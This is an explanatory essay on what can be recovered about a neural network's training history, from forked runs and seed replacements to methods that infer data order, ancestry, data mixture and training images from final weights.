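Ordinary checkpoints can't show when the outcome became settled in this sense. ResNet-20's weights keep changing after step 2,000, and one sequence of checkpoints can't show whether another data order would have led to a different region. The researchers compared the networks' errors, not their circuits, so two networks in the same region can still differ, and networks separated by a barrier may still use similar mechanisms.

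The two experiments found opposite effects of history. In the bacteria, earlier changes made a new outcome possible, while in the image classifiers, early training ruled out outcomes that were possible at the start. Both effects can be described as changes in the probability that a restart from step k leads to a given outcome. Estimating this probability at several values of k shows when the outcome became more or less likely, whereas the original record shows only when it happened.

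An experimenter can give two copies of a network the same data in the same order, apart from one deliberate change, as in Truong's experiment with pulses of weight decay. This is an advantage over work with revived bacteria, because nobody can make a population repeat the same mutations.

Each replay with bacteria tests an enormous number of cells, whereas a forked training run gives one result after what may be weeks of computing. If a mechanism fails to form in all five of five forks, its true chance of forming from that checkpoint could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence). Forks are therefore much better at detecting large effects on common outcomes than at measuring the chance of rare ones.

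### Many restarts, one history

Forks also share all the training that came before they split. Ten forks from step 20,000 of one run show what tends to follow from that checkpoint, but not how often training reaches a similar state. The citrate replays had the same limitation because they all started from one population's history. The other 11 populations allow that comparison, and Leon and colleagues report that none of them had evolved citrate use after 30 years.

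The fossil record often lets biologists compare separate histories of a similar trait. Whales and fish evolved fins independently, so biologists have more than one history from which to judge how readily fins evolve. A thousand checkpoints from one training run give a very detailed history, but only of that run. Saving checkpoints more often would date events more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether the same events would happen with another random seed.

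Several runs may still share a peculiarity of their starting point. Minnich and Hovde, in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025), argue that Lenski's original strain lacked a working copy of a key gene. They think all 12 populations would probably have evolved citrate use quickly if he had started with a different strain. If they are right, the change was rare partly because of the strain he chose. The replays would still show that history mattered for that strain.

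Training runs that differ only in their random seed likewise can't show whether an event would happen under another recipe. Even within one recipe, ten seeds give only a rough estimate. A circuit that forms in all ten could still fail to form in as many as a quarter of all runs.

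## What final weights reveal when no checkpoints were saved

Replays and forked runs need a saved state to start from, and the public has none for most neural networks. Anyone who wants to know how such a network developed has to train it again, train something similar, or work from the final weights. How much they can learn from each approach depends on how much of the original training recipe is still available.

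### Three situations

Researchers can sometimes repeat the run exactly, but they need the training code, the starting weights, the data in its original order, and hardware and software that do the arithmetic in the same way. Computers round as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1 gives 1. Large runs split sums across many chips, which may add the parts in a different order each time.

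Researchers can check whether they have repeated a training run exactly by comparing the final weights, which must match the original's to the last digit. If they match, researchers can treat checkpoints from any point in the repeat as the original run's own. Small networks, such as those that learned modular addition, are the best candidates for exact repeats.

If the weights don't match, or part of the recipe is missing, researchers can still train related models. These may share the original model's architecture and training text but use a different random seed or data order, like the 14-million-parameter Pythia rerun. Researchers can save checkpoints of these models as often as they want and intervene in their training. But each model has its own history, so researchers can only infer from it what happened in the original run.

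In the worst case, only the final weights exist, and nobody has the data or computing power to train a comparable model. Researchers can still test what the model does, measure its weights and compare it with other public models, but later training updates will have erased some evidence of its past. They can learn a little more about the past of a fine-tuned model, because its base model is often public too.

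### Models without public checkpoints

In late 2026, most of the models that people use have no public checkpoints. Companies that keep a model's weights private don't publish its checkpoints, and for the vast majority of released models, outsiders can get only the final weights and the base model, according to *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). GPT-2, which researchers still use to study circuits, has no earlier checkpoints, and some newer models have checkpoints only from the end of each training stage.

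The exceptions are mostly small research models. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* needed fairly dense checkpoints, and its nine models, from four families, had at most 13 billion parameters.

### How recently a model saw something

To test a method for recovering history from a finished model, researchers need a model whose history they already know. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) made one by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, in six stages. Each stage had questions and answers about a different group of famous people, drawn from a set of 16,000. The team replaced every name with a random string such as "sjdhf" so that the model could not use what it had already learned about the person. Then they asked a new kind of question, such as what "sjdhf" means, and recorded the model's internal activity.

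When the researchers averaged the activity for each group and projected it onto a suitable plane, the six averages lay along a line in the order of training. The activity for individual names overlapped a lot, but a probe (a simple linear classifier) could still tell first-stage names from last-stage names with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers tested the probes only on names left out of the probes' training. Neighbouring stages were harder to tell apart, especially early ones.

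The probe's accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers mixed the six groups from the start, used a model without the fine-tuning, or shuffled the probe's labels. The probe might still be detecting only how strongly the model reacts to a name, or how confident the model is. In a version with two stages, the researchers therefore selected names so that both stages matched on six properties of the model's activity, such as its overall size. In a separate test, they matched seven properties of the model's predictions. Compared with dropping the same number of names at random, each kind of matching hurt the probes at only two of the last ten token positions, but what signal the probes detect is still unknown.

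It is also unclear what the signal measures. When the team trained on one group again as a seventh stage, that group moved to the "most recent" end of the line, so the signal doesn't record when the model first learned something. The extra stage sometimes reversed the order of other groups. Training on a group for 15 epochs instead of 5 also moved it towards the recent end. Someone studying a model with an unknown history could therefore mistake heavy training for recent training. But recency can't be the whole explanation, because the probes still reached about 63% after 30 more epochs on all the data mixed together.

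The probes also need examples from known stages, which a lost run doesn't provide. The direction from the fifth group's average to the sixth's also put the four earlier groups in the right order, so a researcher might be able to fine-tune a finished model in two known stages and use the resulting direction to order what it learned before. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest this as future work. The method would probably order topics better than single training examples. When the same people appeared in both of two stages with different questions, probes correctly identified which stage had contained a particular question only about 60% of the time.

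### Traces of data order

Language models tend to give slightly higher probabilities to texts they saw late in training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this tendency to test whether one model derives from another. Suppose Alice has trained a model and suspects that Bob's model is a fine-tuned copy of it.

1. Alice takes a random sample of her training texts and notes when her model saw each one.
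2. She calculates the log-probability that Bob's model gives to each text, and subtracts the log-probability from an unrelated model. This allows for some texts being easy for any model.
3. She calculates the rank correlation between these differences and the training order.

If Alice shuffled her data and Bob's model is independent of hers, any correlation is due to chance. The real correlations are only between 0.001 and 0.1, but the samples are very large. With a million texts, chance correlations are typically around 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 is ten times the usual size and would almost never arise by chance.

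The team tried this on more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia or OLMo models, so the right answers were known. For all but six, the probability of so strong a correlation arising by chance was at most about 1 in 100 million. The clearest failures were three models that fine-tuning had badly damaged, with losses of 4.5 to 5.6 on the original training data, compared with about 3 for their base models. As a control, the team tested two Pythia models of the same size that EleutherAI had trained separately, and found almost no correlation between the order of one model's data and the other's predictions.

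The traces can last a long time. An OLMo model still showed the order of its first pass through the data after training on another 544 billion tokens.

The test contradicted EleutherAI's documentation for pythia-2.8b-deduped, which says the model was trained on the version of the Pile without near-duplicates. The model's predictions instead follow the data order of the version that contains them. Kuditipudi and colleagues put the probability of this match occurring by chance at 10⁻⁶⁰. Researchers often use this model to study training, and any who compared it with its counterpart to measure the effect of removing duplicates may have drawn the wrong conclusion.

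The test needs the original texts in their original order, so it can confirm a proposed order but can't discover an unknown one. It also can't date a single text, because even a correlation of 0.1 accounts for only 1% of the variation in the ranks.

The weights alone can also reveal ancestry. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that in a family of 21 models, the distance between two models' weights correlated at 0.99 with the number of parent–child links between them. Distance doesn't show which model is the parent, so they also used the share of extreme values among the weights, which grew almost steadily during general training and shrank almost steadily during specialised training. This measure identifies the parent only if one knows which kind of training a model went through. It also can't date a model on its own, since unrelated models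 can have very different values.

### The amount, date and mixture of the data

Final weights also contain information about how much data a model learned from, and which data. In *Dataset Size Recovery from Fine-Tuned Model Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues estimated how many images someone had used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by comparing its weights with those of models fine-tuned on known numbers of images. Their average error was 0.36 images. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used the verb tenses a language model associates with different years to estimate when its training data ended. The average error was 0.85 years over 13 models with known cut-off dates. The cut-off date may be years earlier than the training itself.

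WARP, the method of Huang and colleagues, estimates the mixture of data used in fine-tuning, such as how much of it was sports news and how much business news. It needs the base model, the fine-tuned model, and some examples of each kind of data. Because the real checkpoints are missing, it uses stand-ins made by mixing the two sets of weights:

w_α = (1 − α)·w_base + α·w_tuned

With α = 0.2, for example, every weight is a fifth of the way from its old value to its new one. The method then has three steps.

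1. Make 15 stand-ins, evenly spaced between the two models.
2. At each stand-in, calculate the direction in which each example would push the weights, and measure how well this agrees with the direction to the fine-tuned model. Average the results for each kind of data.
3. Turn these averages into shares, using either a simple formula or a small network trained on models with known mixtures.

The team fine-tuned BERT and the smallest GPT-2 on 40 known mixtures from each of four text collections. The errors below are averages over the collections. An error of 0.05 means the estimated shares were off by 5 percentage points on average.

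| Method | Error, BERT | Error, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Judge separately whether each example was in the training data | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| Simple formula, real checkpoints | 0.214 | 0.154 |
| Simple formula, stand-ins | 0.086 | 0.130 |
| Trained network, real checkpoints | 0.074 | 0.121 |
| Trained network, stand-ins | 0.047 | 0.104 |

TIES, a related way of mixing the weights, gave the best result for BERT, 0.046. The error figures in the paper's discussion differ slightly from those in its table, but the table agrees with the abstract. The discussion's claim that the simple formula beats every baseline is wrong for BERT, where judging each example separately did better.

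Surprisingly, made-up checkpoints work better than real ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to noise: a real run zigzags because batches of data differ and the size of the updates changes, while the made-up checkpoints lie on a smooth path. This is plausible, particularly for the trained network. It receives 150 numbers per model (ten kinds of data at 15 checkpoints) and has only 32 models to learn from, so it can easily fit the noise.

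The formula for the stand-ins suggests another reason. Subtracting a stand-in from the fine-tuned model gives

w_tuned − w_α = (1 − α)(w_tuned − w_base)

so the direction to the fine-tuned model is the same at every stand-in. It is the direction of the total change, which is the sum of all the updates. That is a sensible thing to measure if the question is how much each kind of data contributed overall.

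For the same reason, the stand-ins are not evidence about what happened during training. Suppose one run learns from sports news first and business news second, another does the reverse, and both end with the same weights. Their stand-ins would be identical even though their real checkpoints would differ. An ability that appeared and then faded could be missing from all 15 stand-ins. The result also depends on the path chosen between the two models. For GPT-2, spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between them, gave an error of 0.172, worse than guessing equal shares.

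### Reconstructing images by simulated training

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Dynamics to Reconstruct Training Data from Deep Neural Networks*, went further and tried to recover the training images. They fine-tuned an image classifier, ResNet-18, on a small set of pictures and kept only the starting and final weights. Their method begins with images of noise, trains a copy of the starting network on them, and compares the resulting weights with the real final weights. It then adjusts the images to bring the two sets of weights closer, and repeats the process thousands of times.

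They scored the results against the real pictures with a similarity measure on which identical images get 1. The average was 0.31 for a network trained on 20 images, 0.20 for 50 and 0.12 for 120. Even at these scores, most of the pictures in the two smaller sets are recognisable, as are about 80 of the 120. An earlier method scored 0.08 on the set of 50.

This works because the network has far more weights than the pictures have pixel values. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, while 50 of these small pictures contain only 153,600 pixel values. Large language models, by contrast, have fewer weights than training tokens. The largest Pythia model was trained on about 25 tokens per weight.

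The simulated training run can recover the pictures without matching the real run. The real run used batches of 20 images. When the team assumed batches of 12 or 32 and adjusted the learning rate to suit, the pictures were about as good. But a different batch size changes the number of updates, so the simulated network went through a different series of states. Recovering the data therefore isn't evidence that the simulation passed through the same stages as the real run. A method may not need to simulate training at all. *TLDR* reconstructs images similar to the training data without using any information about the training process.

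### Putting the epochs in order

In *An Investigation of the Weight Space to Monitor the Training Progress*, Schürholt and Borth (2020) tried to recover the order of events more directly. They trained two types of small network, 250 of each, on handwritten digits and saved the weights after every epoch. They then pooled the saved weights without labels and tried to work out which came from the same run and in what order they were saved.

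Sorting the weights into runs worked perfectly, because weights from the same run are much more alike than weights from different runs. To find the order, the researchers used the fact that early updates are usually larger than late ones. For convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, this method put 69% of successive epochs in the right order, or 73% after the weights were compressed. For plain networks with one hidden layer, it ordered only 36% correctly. Their weights kept changing noticeably late in training, so the size of a change was a poor guide to when it happened.

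This was easier than reconstructing a lost run, because Schürholt and Borth had the weights from every epoch and lacked only the labels. With the final weights alone, there is nothing to put in order, but one can still estimate how long the network trained. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which learned summaries of a network's weights predicted its epoch, accuracy and training settings. Such predictors are trained on large collections of networks with recorded histories.

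### When a circuit formed

These methods recover which data a model learned from, roughly when it last trained on that data, which model it came from, or how long it trained. None of them shows when a mechanism formed. No published method seems to show from final weights alone that, for instance, an induction head formed at step 1,000 rather than step 50,000. Barez and colleagues list the abrupt appearance of induction among the facts that are invisible in a trained model.

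A model's training data and ancestry are easier to recover from its final weights than the date a circuit formed. Data and ancestry leave many small traces, which researchers can add up over a million texts or compare with another known model. A circuit's formation date is a single number, and training keeps adjusting the circuit for as long as the model uses it, so two attention heads that formed at very different times may end up with similar weights.

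Researchers have run a few tests for a link between a network's final state and the path it took. Manning-Coe and colleagues found that very high compressibility suggests a network trained on modular addition did not grok, but compressibility did not indicate this in their task with grids of arrows. The local learning coefficient was no substitute for compressibility, as the two had no relationship.

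The most prominent features in a trained network are not necessarily the ones it learned first. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) tested this by training networks to detect an easy feature and a hard one, and controlling the order. The easy feature accounted for more of the variation in the networks' activity, which could have been because the networks learned it first. But when the researchers trained the hard feature to completion before starting on the easy one, the easy feature still dominated, though by less. Learning order therefore affects prominence slightly, but inferring the order from prominence would have given the wrong answer here.

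*What do Language Models Learn and When?* comes closer to working out from a model's internals when it learned each task. It found that tasks with similar function vectors tend to have similar learning curves, and used this to predict the curves of held-out tasks. The predictions explained between 68% and 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. But each prediction combined the learning curves of other tasks, measured from checkpoints of the same run, so the method would not work if no checkpoints had been saved.

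*The Order Is The Message* (2026) proposes using the order of training data as a tracer. Developers would arrange the data in a known order designed to encourage a certain feature, then watch when and where in the network the influence of that order declines. The paper leaves open whether this would be precise enough. Developers would have to take the measurements during training, so the method can't help with a finished run.

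### What new seeds can establish about a lost run

The remaining option is to use replacement runs, but these invite a confusion that Biderman and colleagues describe in research on which training examples are responsible for a model's behaviour. One approach is to shuffle the data and retrain the model many times. Another is to keep the actual run fixed and measure how each example affected that particular model. The results can differ, partly because data from late in training have more influence, and papers often mix the two approaches up. Similarly, saying that induction heads usually form by step 1,000 with this recipe is different from saying that they formed by step 1,000 in this model.

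Replacement runs can support the second claim if the lost run differs from them only by chance. Suppose researchers train n replacements with the lost model's exact recipe and new random seeds, and date the same event in each. The lost run is then like one more draw from the same process, so its date is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 dates. The chance that it falls outside the range of the replacements is

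2/(n + 1)

With ten replacements this is 18%, and getting it down to 5% takes 39. Ten replacements do better for a claim that an event happened at all. If researchers make that claim only when all ten runs show the event, they will be wrong about the lost run in at most 1 study in 11, because the lost run is no more likely than any of the ten replacements to be the single exception.

This reasoning fails if the new models' recipe differs from the lost model's. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, so a new model with GPT-2's architecture has learned from other data. Even if a hundred such models agreed perfectly, the original text might have had a different effect. The reasoning also fails if someone chose the lost model because it was unusual, for example because it had a strange ability, since it is then not a random sample of the models its recipe produces.

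How closely runs with different seeds agree also matters. In the grokking experiments, all five runs finished memorising at about the same time, so a sixth run with the same settings would very probably have done so too. The timing of the later phases varied, so the five runs give only a range. For the five-object group, the order of learning varied even between networks that ended up alike, so we couldn't determine the lost network's order even if we knew both its recipe and its final weights.

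Replacement runs with new seeds also can't support claims about particular components of the lost model. Head 7 in layer 5 of one model has no special connection to head 7 in layer 5 of another, because random starting weights determine which head takes on which role. Replacement runs might show that some early induction heads usually turn into attention sinks, but they can't show that a given sink in the lost model was once an induction head.

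When a model's training recipe is unknown, agreement between models trained with different recipes is more useful. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* measured when its nine models passed a fixed accuracy on 91 simple tasks. The order of the tasks was similar in every pair of models, with rank correlations from 0.64 to 0.93, averaging 0.81. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came late. The points in training at which models passed the tasks varied. For a similar model with no saved checkpoints, it would be reasonable to infer that it could copy before it could do multi-step arithmetic, but not when it learned either.

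Even this order depends on how one defines learning a task. The agreement disappeared when the researchers dated each task by when a model reached a certain fraction of its own best score. A fixed threshold always places tasks that a model never does well late in the order, so the agreement may partly reflect which tasks are hard rather than when the models began to learn them. The study also sampled checkpoints only about every 20 billion tokens, which is too infrequent to show the order of early events such as the formation of induction heads.

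If the lost run's data order survives, researchers may be able to estimate how that particular run's loss changed during training. *Simfluence* (2023) trains a simulator on past runs, using the order of their data and the loss on chosen examples. The simulator then uses a new run's data order to predict how its loss will change. The method was designed for planning future runs, but it could be applied to a lost run in the same way. It would produce an estimated loss curve, which can show a sudden improvement but not the mechanism behind it.

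Researchers can check part of this reasoning by comparing the lost model's final weights with those of the replacements. If the lost model has an attention pattern or an ability that none of the replacements has, it probably didn't come from the same process. A match is weaker evidence, since networks with and without grokking ended up with the same features. A better test is to hide the checkpoints of a well-documented run and treat them as lost. With the ten seeds of a PolyPythias model, for example, researchers could predict one run's dates from the other nine and count how often the predictions are right.
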